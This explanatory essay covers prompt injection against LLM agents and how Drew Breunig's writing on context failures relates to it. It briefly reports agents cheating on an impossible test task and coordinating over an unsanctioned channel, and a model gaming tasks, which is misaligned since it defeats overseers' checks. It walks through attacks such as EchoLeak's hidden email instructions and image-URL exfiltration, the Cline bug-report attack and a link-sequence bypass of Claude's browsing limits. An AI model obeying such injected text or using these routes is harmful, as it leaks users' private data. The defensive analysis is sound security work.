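# Drew Breunig on Prompt Injection as an Unsolved Risk for LLM Agents

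## How prompt injection works and why agents are exposed to it

Drew Breunig writes about artificial intelligence and, according to *Hi, I'm Drew Breunig*, currently runs Cmpnd, a company he cofounded that develops DSPy (a framework for programming language models), and edits *The Context Engineering Handbook* for O'Reilly. In 2025 he wrote notes on four ways the text supplied to a model can spoil its output, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) summarised on his blog. That work bears on prompt injection, an attack in which instructions placed in an application's input make a model act against the wishes of its developer or user, and on what people who build agents can and cannot defend against today.

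### The agent loop

A large language model (LLM) only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop and connects it to tools, which are functions for actions such as searching the web, reading a file or sending an email. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and most agents work the same way.

The program first assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. Software converts the whole prompt into tokens, integers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model processes these tokens and generates new ones, which form either a final answer or a tool call. If they form a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model generates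 a final answer.

An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, according to Bolin, so it may take in a lot of unchecked text. In Codex, each prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a web page that the agent fetched at the third step is still there at the thirtieth, unless the program has condensed the conversation. The page can affect every choice in between.

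In OpenAI's interface, each item in the prompt is labeled with a role, and the roles have an order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. But the model receives these labels in the same stream as everything else, and no separate mechanism enforces the order. Whether the model follows it depends on what it learned in training.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined models' internal activity to test how well that learning holds up. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the tags for five different roles and trained a simple classifier to tell from this activity which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could only learn the effect of the tag. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening, where the style of the text affected the scores far more than the tags did.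 Text in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the right tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the researchers tagged the entire conversation as coming from the user.

This affects how agents behave. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the attack succeeded 2% of the time where their measure of confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. In a related test, they reworded the injected text in a different style while keeping the same argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The second result is more telling because it shows that style helped the attacks succeed and was not merely correlated with success.

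### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older security flaw. Programs use SQL to query databases, and a carelessly written program builds its queries by pasting whatever a visitor typed into the middle of a command. If the visitor types a username that contains another command, such as one to delete a table, the database runs it. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, saw the same mistake in applications built on language models and proposed calling it prompt injection. Riley Goodside had just shown that an application using GPT-3 to translate text would drop the translation if the text contained instructions to do something else.

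Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The developer sends the database a command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database treats that text as a value and never as a command. Willison (2025) regards this as complete protection, which is why he has little patience for the argument that no security fix is perfect.

In his 2022 post, Willison hoped that language models would get something similar, with one slot for instructions and another for data. One GPT-3 model already had two such slots, and attacks placed in the data slot still worked. By April 2023, he had added a note that the idea was extremely difficult, "if not impossible", on the current architecture.

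A database parses the command and handles the value separately, but a language model processes the contents of the two slots in the same way. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that inside the model there is no data and no instruction, only a prediction of the next token from the tokens so far. Developers can train a model to favour text with one label over text with another, or mark the data with special characters. These measures help, but they add a distinction to a system that does not have one built in.

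A second difference comes from the assistant's job. A username never has a legitimate reason to contain a database command, but an email often contains a request that the user may well want the assistant to act on. So even with a perfect detector of instructions, a developer could not strip them all out without removing much of what makes the assistant useful.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but if the model can't be, the sensible course is to limit how often it goes wrong and how much damage it can do. His argument is about present-day models and doesn't prove that all possible models share the problem,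 though the measurements by Ye and colleagues also support his conclusion.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In a direct injection, the attacker types the malicious text into the application. For example, someone using a company's translation service enters text that makes it recite the company's hidden instructions instead of translating. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the text somewhere the application will read it, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, without using the application themselves. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in their CV telling the recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve it.

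For agents, the distinction between direct and indirect injection is worth keeping because it determines who is harmed. A person who injects instructions directly is misusing their own session, and often the worst result is embarrassment for the company. In an indirect injection, the victim is a user who has done nothing unusual, and the attacker uses that user's access. Some researchers see no need for the distinction. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) mentions it in a footnote and then uses one term for both.

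Jailbreaking is a different attack, in which someone tries to talk a model out of its safety rules so that it will produce, say, a recipe for napalm. Willison (2024) devoted a post to separating the two terms because people kept confusing them. He worries that developers who think prompt injection means jailbreaking tend to conclude that it is the model vendor's problem and ignore it. The techniques can overlap. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection when the user's text imitates a more privileged part of the prompt, such as the system instructions.

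### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), Willison tried to give users a rule they could apply without knowing any of this. He wrote that an agent is dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could send the data out. Untrusted content means any text or image that an attacker could have written or altered. An attacker can "easily trick" an agent with all three into fetching the user's data and sending it out, which security people call exfiltration.

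The word "easily" reflects when it was written. Developers have since put a lot of effort into training models to resist such text, and in June 2026 Willison accepted that this had made attacks much harder. He still advised against any deployment in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

An email assistant has all three capabilities almost by definition. Suppose a company's assistant can read an employee's mail, search the company's documents and send messages. A stranger emails the employee and includes instructions for the assistant to find a confidential contract and forward it. When the employee later asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant calls its mail tool, and the program appends every new message to the prompt, including the stranger's. If the injection works, the model's next output is a search for the contract. The program runs the search with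 the employee's permissions and appends the document to the prompt. The model then outputs a call to email the contract, and the program sends it. The employee gets a summary that may look normal.

The assistant had permission to make every tool call in this story, and nobody broke into anything. The logged calls would look like an employee's assistant reading mail, finding a file and sending a message.

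If the assistant has no access to private data, the stranger's email can still steer it, but it can't find the contract. A mailbox also contains private data, including password resets, so turning off document search removes only part of this access. To remove all of it, the assistant would have to read the stranger's email without being able to reach anything else of value.

If the assistant instead has no access to untrusted content, a stranger has no way to give it instructions. An assistant that reads only what its owner wrote can still search documents and send messages. But this restriction would make an email assistant nearly useless, since anyone who has the address can write to it.

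If the agent loses external communication, the model may still obey the email and the contract may still enter the prompt, but the contract cannot be sent out. External communication is usually the easiest capability to give up. In June 2026, OpenAI released an optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT that limits outbound requests, though OpenAI warns that an injection can still distort the answers the user sees.

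That last route is hard to close because an agent can send information through any request to an outside server, even without a dedicated "send" tool. Anthropic had restricted its Claude chatbot to opening web addresses that came from the user, from its own search results or from pages it had already fetched. Willison reported in July 2026 that Ayush Paul got around this restriction by building a site whose links let the model spell out a word by choosing which page to open next. Paul recovered a user's name, city and employer from the sequence of visits. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following links on the pages it fetched.

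### EchoLeak

The best-documented case of prompt injection in a commercial product closely resembles the email example. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built a working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their mail and files. They reported the attack, later named EchoLeak, privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct it in *EchoLeak*.

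An attacker sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material, and the instructions led it to write sensitive details into the web address of an image in its reply. Copilot could not send email by itself, but the employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the address and the data in it to the attacker. The employee only had to use Copilot as usual, without clicking on anything.

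Microsoft had three safeguards in place. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, but careful wording got past it. The other two failed for quite conventional reasons. A filter that removed external links from replies missed an alternative way of writing them. Images could load only from approved domains, but one of those domains belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request.

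Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the public advisory, CVE-2025-32711, followed on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that the theft was possible in a widely used product, but it doesn't show how often criminals attempt it.

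Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an injection causing concrete data theft from a production system, which is hard to reconcile with Willison's records. When the news broke, Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, described it as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. The list he published that month names fourteen, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. In almost every case, the vendor had blocked the route by which data could leave but had not stopped the model from following injected text.

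### Harm without theft

The trifecta covers only data theft. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, pointed out that malicious instructions alone may be enough to cause harm when an agent's tools can do damage directly. An agent that reads web pages and can delete files needs no private data or outside connection to do harm. One that reads product reviews and can place orders could spend its owner's money. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add attacks that corrupt an agent's answers or exhaust its resources.

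In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison called this the one problem with his rule. He welcomed Meta's version, the Agents Rule of Two, which widens the third capability from communicating externally to "change state or communicate externally". Changing state means taking any action that alters something, such as deleting, buying or publishing.

Two incidents that Willison covered in 2026 show why the wider wording is needed. Håkon Måløy found that hidden instructions in a source document could make Copilot for Word alter the document a user was drafting and copy the instructions into it, so that the new document would infect the next. The instructions can spread this way without any data leaving the organization. The second incident involved Cline, a coding tool whose maintainers used an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports. Adnan Khan discovered that anyone could make the agent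 run commands through the title of a bug report. The agent had no access to the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline, but it could tamper with stored files that a more privileged release process would later load. The maintainers were slow to act on Khan's warning, and an anonymous attacker published a version of Cline that installed extra software on its users' machines.

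## Breunig's account of how context steers agents, and what he says about injection

Breunig mostly writes about agents that go wrong when nobody is attacking them. Their prompts fill up with stale results, wrong guesses and descriptions of tools they don't need, and their work gets worse. His explanation starts from the fact that anything in the prompt can affect what the model does next, which also makes prompt injection possible. A reader could easily assume that he has published a position on injection too.

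### His statements on injection

Breunig does not discuss prompt injection, the lethal trifecta or the design patterns of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues in his two best-known posts, *How Long Contexts Fail* (22 June 2025) and *How to Fix Your Context* (26 June 2025). He also does not discuss them in his posts of 6 December 2025 and 14 April 2026, in four pieces about agents that he published between August and October 2026, or in two long interviews from 2025, O'Reilly's *Context Engineering with Drew Breunig* and Chroma's *Drew Breunig on the Origins of Context Engineering*. These sources therefore give no basis for attributing Willison's views on the subject to Breunig.

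Breunig comes close to discussing injection when he writes about harnesses, the programs that run the loop around a model. In *Harnesses are Situated Agents* (14 August 2026), he says the harness determines what ends up in the context, how the loop runs and what gets saved. He sorts what it manages into layers, from the current session out to the code repository, the agent's memory, the team and the organization. The team layer includes bug reports, and he treats this material as a way to help an agent fit its surroundings. He doesn't discuss how other people can also write to this layer, although the attack on Cline began with the title of a bug report.

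Two weeks later, in *Who Taught the Models to Do That?* (30 August 2026), Breunig wrote about a July 2026 security incident in which OpenAI agents accidentally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He quotes the evaluation group METR, which said the incident began when an agent got stuck on an impossible test task, looked for ways to cheat, and found an unsanctioned message board where over a thousand other agents were already collaborating. Breunig objected to press coverage that dwelt on the agents' supposed motives. He argued that labs had deliberately trained their models to persist and coordinate, so the surprise was the channel the agents found, not that they acted on one another's instructions. An attacker could exploit that habit by writing text that looks like a message from another agent, but Breunig doesn't make this connection, and in the steps he quotes, no outsider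 plants any instructions.

In *The State of Context Engineering*, a talk he published on 24 October 2026, Breunig said that every advance in models changes "what we delegate to the model and what systems must enforce". He was talking about reliability, though a security engineer might say the same. His examples were pieces of code that trim an agent's history or choose its tools.

### His exchange with Willison

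Breunig and Willison have read each other's work for years, mostly on subjects other than prompt injection. Willison tagged twenty posts with Breunig's name between May 2023 and April 2026, and none of them also has his prompt injection tag. About a third are about maps and databases. The last is about security, but it covers how much defenders must spend on finding bugs.

On 13 June 2025 Willison wrote up the paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues on his blog, and he published his post on the lethal trifecta the same month. On 29 June he summarised Breunig's *How to Fix Your Context* and remarked that "context quarantine", Breunig's term for giving a subtask its own separate context, was what he had been calling sub-agents. Although he had spent much of the month writing about injection, he didn't connect it with any of this.

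Breunig told Chroma that *How Long Contexts Fail* got little notice until the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the phrase "context engineering" and people looked for something to read about it. Willison was among those who pointed them to Breunig's posts. Breunig also said that when a new model comes out, he reads what Willison has to say and waits a couple of weeks. His citations of Willison in 2026 are brief. In August he linked to Willison's timeline of the Hugging Face incident, and in October he adopted Willison's phrase "relentlessly proactive" to describe current models.

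### Four ways a context fails

Breunig's account grew out of an appendix to Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, a model that could take in a million tokens. In it, Google's researchers explained how they had got the model to play Pokémon and where it had gone wrong. In *How Long Contexts Fail*, Breunig combined their observations with other research and named four kinds of failure.

Context poisoning happens when a hallucination or other error enters the context and the model keeps referring to it. The Pokémon agent's context included its goals, and once a false belief about the game got into them, the agent could chase an impossible goal for a very long time. In his 2026 talk, Breunig gave the example of Gemini playing the original *Pokémon Red*, in which the player has to bring a thirsty guard some lemonade. In the 2004 remake, the guard wants tea. Gemini had learned about the tea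 in training, and once tea was on its to-do list, it spent hours trying to find some.

Breunig's definition of "poisoning" doesn't require an attacker, though the word suggests one. In the same talk, he loosened the definition to cover anything in the context "that shouldn't be there". Taken literally, that would include a planted instruction, but the examples he mentioned were a hallucination and a bad fact.

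Context distraction occurs when the context grows so long that the model relies on it and neglects what it learned in training. Once its context grew well past 100,000 tokens, the Pokémon agent tended to repeat moves from its history instead of making new plans. Breunig also cited a Databricks study in which the accuracy of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, began to fall at around 32,000 tokens.

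Context confusion comes from superfluous material. In Breunig's most striking example, researchers gave a compressed version of a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, a query and descriptions of all 46 tools in a benchmark, and it failed. It succeeded when they gave it only 19 tools. The longer prompt was well within the model's limit, so the problem was the extra descriptions, not a lack of room. He also pointed to a Berkeley leaderboard for tool use, where every model did worse when given more than one tool, and all of them sometimes called a tool when none was relevant.

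Context clash is worse, because the new material contradicts something already in the context. A team from Microsoft and Salesforce took benchmark prompts and spread the information in each over several turns. Scores fell by 39% on average, and OpenAI's o3 dropped from 98.1 to 64.1. The models guessed at answers before they had all the facts, and those wrong guesses stayed in the context and influenced the final answer.

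Breunig therefore warned people who build agents that tools written by somebody else are more likely to have descriptions and instructions that clash with the rest of the prompt. Many developers connect such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to plug outside services into a model. In the O'Reilly interview, he gave the example of a developer who wants replies in JSON but uses tools defined in XML, a different data format. This is as close as his 2025 work gets to injection, because a stranger's text enters the prompt as instructions, though the stranger in his warning means no harm.

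### What researchers have found since

Those figures describe models from 2024 and 2025, so they are a poor guide to how often current ones fail. Breunig noted in June 2025 that large models, especially those trained to reason, were already getting better at ignoring unnecessary material. The underlying effect has lasted, though.

Of the newer results, the one Breunig reported in October 2026 bears most on injection. Carolina Camassa and Derek Shiller told 13 models to answer every question by translating it into Russian. They then filled the chat history with up to 50 turns in which the assistant had answered in French, and asked another question. Gemma 3 12B, a small model, followed the instruction less than half the time after only a few such turns. Claude Opus 4.6 followed it for much longer but also lapsed. The history contained no instruction to use French, so the examples alone were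 enough to override an explicit instruction.

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found a similar effect in agents. Models attend strongly to their own earlier replies and copy them as if they were worked examples, which narrows the range of actions they try next. Both studies concern text in the assistant's own turns, where an outsider can't normally write, so they are only indirect evidence about text in emails and web pages.

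On 14 October 2026, Breunig added a failure he calls context inertia to his list. A model settles on an explanation or an aim and keeps pursuing it even when the evidence contradicts it. He considers this a mixture of poisoning and distraction, made worse by training for persistence. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent spent hours on software package versions when the bug was elsewhere. Anthropic's remedy was to stop each agent after a fixed time and have it write a short note, then start a fresh agent with the files and the note but none of the conversation. A team led by Shangyin Tan at Berkeley tried a similar approach on research agents that had stalled. The agents whose context they wiped improved by 4.5% to 9.2% over their next 30 attempts, while the others gained less than 2% at up to twice the cost. In a study by Jack Cai and Christos Ziakas, summarising the history instead of deleting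 it did not fix the problem. Breunig suspects that a summary may preserve the idea the model is stuck on. He doesn't expect inertia to be a permanent limit, since labs can train against it.

Breunig still teaches the original four failures. For *Avoiding Prompt Debt & Other Context Failures*, a talk at the QCon conference in San Francisco in November 2026, he planned to break a simple bug-fixing agent in each of the four ways.

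### How far his premise explains injection

All four failures rest on the premise, which Breunig stated in June 2025, that if a builder puts something in the context, the model "has to pay attention to it". Four days later, in *How to Fix Your Context*, he wrote more broadly that every token in the context influences the model's behavior, for better or worse. He has not applied this idea to injection, but it partly explains injection.

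Breunig's account explains why a stranger's email can affect an agent at all. Once the harness puts text in the model's context, it can't stop that text from influencing the model. If 27 unneeded tool descriptions, all written in good faith, can make a model fail a task it would otherwise complete, a paragraph written to change the outcome will probably have some effect too.

An injection, however, must steer the model toward a specific action, while a superfluous tool description only makes the output worse in some way that nobody chose. The attacker in the email example needs the assistant to make two particular calls, one to find the contract and one to send it. Breunig's premise doesn't explain why the model would make those calls rather than write a slightly muddled summary. When Ye and colleagues reworded their injected text in another style, it succeeded far less often, though it was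 in the context both times. Their explanation, that models judge who is speaking largely by style, supplies the reason missing from Breunig's premise.

Some of Breunig's own examples show that context doesn't always override a model's training. He told O'Reilly about "fighting the weights", his name for asking a model to do something its training pushes against. OpenAI's hidden prompt for image requests told the model nine times, partly in capitals, not to comment on the picture, because it had been trained to keep a conversation going. In August 2026, Breunig cited an Anthropic test in which a short instruction not to cheat cut the rate at which Claude Opus 4.1 gamed its tasks from 52% to 18%. That is a large effect for one instruction, but the model still cheated almost a fifth of the time. If training can outweigh what a developer writes in the prompt, it may also outweigh what an attacker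 writes there. Breunig's premise that context steers agents is a good reason to treat no untrusted text as harmless, but developers can't use it to predict how often an attack will work.

### Where an accident differs from an attack

Breunig's remedies sort text by whether the task needs it. He ends *How to Fix Your Context* by asking builders whether everything in the context is "earning its keep", and demonstrates a small program called Provence that deletes whatever doesn't help answer a question. Given the Wikipedia article on Alameda, California, and a question about ways to leave the town, it cut 95% of the text and kept the relevant part. This works well on clutter, but when an employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the task needs the stranger's email too. To catch it, a builder has to ask who could have written the text, which a relevance filter doesn't check. An attacker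 can also write an email to pass the filter. EchoLeak worked only because Copilot retrieved the malicious email when the employee asked a question.

Context length also matters less for injection than for inertia. Breunig starts to worry at around 200,000 tokens and often advises people to delete the context and start again, but one short email may be all an attacker needs. Starting again also helps less, because the fixes for inertia discard the conversation and keep the files. In the Copilot for Word attack, the instructions had copied themselves into a document, and in the Cline attack, the damage was in stored files, so a new agent would inherit both.

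The largest difference is that an attacker can adapt to the defence. Once a builder has cut 46 tools to 19 to prevent accidental errors, the other 27 descriptions stay out of the context, but an attacker can reword blocked text to get it past the defence. The title of *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper Willison wrote about in November 2025, refers to this advantage.

It also changes how useful a given success rate is. Suppose a fix reduces some failure from 10% of runs to 1%. Most builders would be pleased with that if clutter caused the failure. But an attacker can send a hundred emails, and if each has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. The attacker can also see which versions fail and rewrite them, so the 1% that the builder measured may not last.

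## Securing agents by limiting what they can do

If an attacker can keep rewriting an email until it fools an agent, a builder can assume that an attack will eventually succeed and limit what the agent can do afterwards. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues took this approach in June 2025. They think general-purpose agents, which have powerful tools and accept any task, are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees as long as both the agents and their defences rely on current language models. They point to computer vision, where over a decade of research has produced no general fix for adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier.

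An agent built for one task is easier to secure, because its builder knows which actions the task needs and can rule out the rest. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action that harms the system or its surroundings. This restriction also covers the agent's output, which can leak data through a link or mislead another agent. In his notes on the paper, Willison recommended assuming that anyone who gets text into a prompt controls everything the model does next, including its tool calls.

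This position is strong because it doesn't require the model to resist prompt injection. Ordinary code around the model enforces the limits, and no wording in an email can change what that code allows.

### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build such an agent. In the strictest, the action-selector, the model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the result. For example, a shop's chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or point them to the password settings. Because the model never reads documents or web pages, text in them can't steer it, but it also can't summarise an email.

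A plan-then-execute agent must commit to a list of tool calls before it reads outside content. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add a tool call or change the recipient, but it can still change the body of the email.

Map-reduce suits jobs with many documents, such as finding this month's invoices and sending them to the accounts department. The program gives each file to a separate model that has no tools and can only answer yes or no. A later step collects the matching files and sends them. A malicious file can make the model count it as an invoice, as a fake invoice could, but it can't affect how the agent treats the other files.

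*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) introduced a design with two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted content, while a quarantined model reads that content and has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into named variables. The privileged model can use a variable's name in a tool call, for example to send its contents to a certain address, and ordinary software fills in the text when it makes the call.

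Code-then-execute extends this approach by having the privileged model write a complete program before any untrusted content arrives. The program can call tools and pass text to quarantined models, so it can express more than a fixed list of steps. In the calendar example, the entry can still alter what the boss receives, as it can with plan-then-execute.

Context-minimization mainly guards against malicious instructions in the user's own prompt. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds instructions to offer a huge discount. The program has the model turn the request into a database query, then deletes the customer's words before the model writes its reply.

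Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise builders to combine patterns because no single pattern covers every threat. Most of the six patterns tightly control which actions an agent takes but protect the content of those actions much less.

### An email assistant under three designs

That gap matters most in the case study of an email and calendar assistant. One of the assistant's jobs is to reply to emails with the information the sender wants, drawn from the user's recent mail. The attacker can send the user emails and calendar invitations, and may want to steal data, send messages in the user's name or hide messages from the user.

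The simplest design asks the user to confirm every consequential action. Confirming is easy on a desktop computer but harder through a smartwatch's voice interface. Skipping the check for messages to colleagues is risky, because an attacker could have the assistant ask a colleague to approve something dangerous. Even a careful user may miss data that the assistant has encoded in invisible characters.

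Under plan-then-execute, the assistant would commit to reading the email, searching recent mail and replying to the sender. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this to make the assistant only slightly less useful, because the choice of steps should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote. But they concede that a hidden instruction in the email could make the assistant search for extra sensitive information and encode it invisibly in the reply. The attacker can do this without adding a step, because the plan already includes searching private mail and replying to the attacker.

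With two models, the planner never reads the stranger's email. The quarantined model still does, and it also needs the private material to draft the reply. It can leak that material through the draft, which the planner sends without reading. The draft could also contain a new injection aimed at a colleague's assistant.

All three designs make it harder for the attacker to add an action, but they leave a weakness here because the user asked for what the attacker needs, a message to a stranger based on private mail. A builder could strip invisible characters from replies and have the user choose which documents the quarantined model sees. The attacker could then steal much less, but the user would have to do some of the work they wanted the assistant to do.

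### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, tries to protect the content of actions too. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explained the flaw in his dual LLM design that prompted CaMeL. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so an instruction planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The planner then sends the document there.

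In CaMeL, the planner writes its program in a restricted form of Python, and a custom interpreter runs it. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the call against a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension that adds checks on the program before it runs, describes this policy as a Python function that returns allow or deny. Bob's supposed address has a label showing that it came from the notes, so the policy can block the email or leave the decision to the user.

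Willison called CaMeL the first mitigation he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. Its developers nevertheless wrote that prompt injection is "not fully solved", because somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and people who see too many approval requests start agreeing to all of them. This could happen in the email case study, where a policy can detect when a reply to an outsider draws on private mail, but legitimate replies do too, so the user would have to approve each one.

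### When to take a tool away

A simpler measure is to remove an agent's dangerous tools once it has read something untrusted. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) used machine-checked proofs to work out when this is enough for plan-then-execute agents.

Dongol compares each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys untrusted content. The agent is secure if an attacker can learn no more from it than from the reference agent. This allows disclosures the user wants. Suppose Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker gains nothing by emailing it an order to send the calendar, because a meeting request would have worked too. But if the email also gets the assistant to include a password reset code, the attacker learns something new, so the assistant isn't secure.

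The main theorem is that an agent passes if, when it first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool an injection could call. This holds whichever text the model obeys, as long as each injection makes only one call and neither the secrets nor the set of calls the program refuses affects when the model obeys. It also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

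Removing an agent's tools protects private data only if it happens early enough. If an agent reads a stranger's email, then a secret, and only then loses its ability to send messages, an injection in the email can make it send the secret first. Removing the tool after the email but before the secret still exposes anything private that was in the agent's memory from the start. If the agent's plan requests the removal as one of its own steps, only removing the tool before the first untrusted read is safe against every such injection.

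Dongol found a similar problem with approvals. If Alice's approval permits the next message whatever it contains, an injection can use it to send her private data, and the program will then refuse her real reply. Approving the exact text prevents this, although an attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the secret matches the approved reply. Builders should therefore tie each approval to a specific message, not to the sending tool.

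The proofs do not cover agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, as in the standard agent loop. They also cover only leaks, not harms such as an injection deleting files. The test does not measure usefulness, so an agent forbidden from doing anything would pass.

### The Rule of Two

Few builders will write proofs and many won't write policies, but they can check a design against Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) on a whiteboard. Under the rule, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person approving its actions, or start a new session with a fresh context.

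Meta suggests that an email assistant read only mail from trusted senders, work in a test environment without real data, or send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then permanently turn off outside communication before it opens internal systems. Dongol's result on late locks suggests that the session must hold nothing private before the switch.

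In November 2025 Willison thought Meta's rule, a wider version of his lethal trifecta, was the best practical advice available. He soon pointed out that Meta's diagram labeled the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as "safe", even though this pair can do harm without any private data. For example, an agent that reads web pages and can delete public files would satisfy the rule. Meta has since changed the diagram's wording and treats the rule as a minimum. The rule is useful for finding designs that are clearly too dangerous, but much less useful for showing that a design is safe.

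### Context quarantine and tool loadout

Two of Breunig's remedies for bad context partly resemble these defences. Context quarantine gives parts of a job to sub-agents with their own contexts, and tool loadout gives the model only the tool definitions relevant to its task. In *How to Fix Your Context*, he recommends both because they improve output, and he doesn't compare them with security patterns.

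His main example of quarantine is Anthropic's research system, in which a lead agent sends sub-agents to investigate different parts of a question. The system did 90.2% better than a single agent on Anthropic's internal evaluation. If a sub-agent reads a malicious web page, the page itself stays in that sub-agent's context. If that sub-agent has no private data and no tools that could do damage, it can do little harm.

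But the sub-agent then condenses its findings for the lead agent. An injection can make the sub-agent include instructions in those findings, which gives the attack a route to any tools the lead agent has. The dual LLM pattern blocks this route by keeping the quarantined model's text away from the planner. Breunig's version can't do that, because the lead agent needs to read the findings to use them.

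*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that the problem persists even when every agent in a group runs CaMeL. The researchers asked a system made up of an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator followed their plans, but the orchestrator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step to send the email.

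Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner has no access to the data channel's contents. They tested 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents had crossed between agents in the way just described.

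Those averages depend heavily on older models. Without protection, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 but none succeeded against GPT-5.5, so the benchmark couldn't show any benefit for GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still get through. They also ran CaMeL without any policies, so their results cover unplanned actions but not tampering with the data in planned ones. The better argument for multi-CaMeL is that its mechanism doesn't depend on how well the attacker words the attack.

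Tool loadout can limit an attack if the program chooses the agent's tools from the user's request alone, before the agent reads anything untrusted, and then refuses calls to any other tool. An injected instruction to delete a calendar will fail if the agent has no tool for that. Leaving a tool's description out of the prompt isn't enough if the program would still run a call to that tool. Choosing tools again midway is also risky, because by then the attacker's text may influence the choice.

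However, the tools an agent needs for its task can still be dangerous. An assistant that has to search mail and send replies will keep both tools, which are the ones an attacker needs to steal emails. In another case study, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant that can only find and move files. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

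### Dr. Skill

In July 2026, Breunig returned to loadouts. *Manage Your Agent's Loadout with Dr. Skill* (Breunig, 2026) described a developer whose company agent loaded over 600 skills (packaged instructions for particular tasks) because it pulled in everything his colleagues had written. Breunig had found nearly 100 skills in his own agent after it kept choosing the wrong one for taking notes. He built Dr. Skill, a program that scans an agent's skills and MCP servers for 34 kinds of issue.

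Most of Breunig's examples are about clutter, such as duplicate skills and overlapping descriptions, but a few concern security. Dr. Skill can catch a password or key in a file that a developer is about to share, a server package with no fixed version, and a server that has rewritten one of its tool descriptions. *DrSkill*, a note by the blogger Sébastien, lists another check that Breunig's announcement leaves out, for tool text that contains hidden instructions or steers the model toward or away from other tools.

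That check makes Dr. Skill the closest thing to an injection defence in Breunig's work, because it could catch a malicious tool description before the agent uses it. But it inspects the agent's setup, not the emails and web pages that arrive while the agent is running, so it would not have stopped EchoLeak. According to Sébastien's note, it also connects to MCP servers only when the user asks, which probably limits how much of a server's live text it can check.

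### What the limits cost

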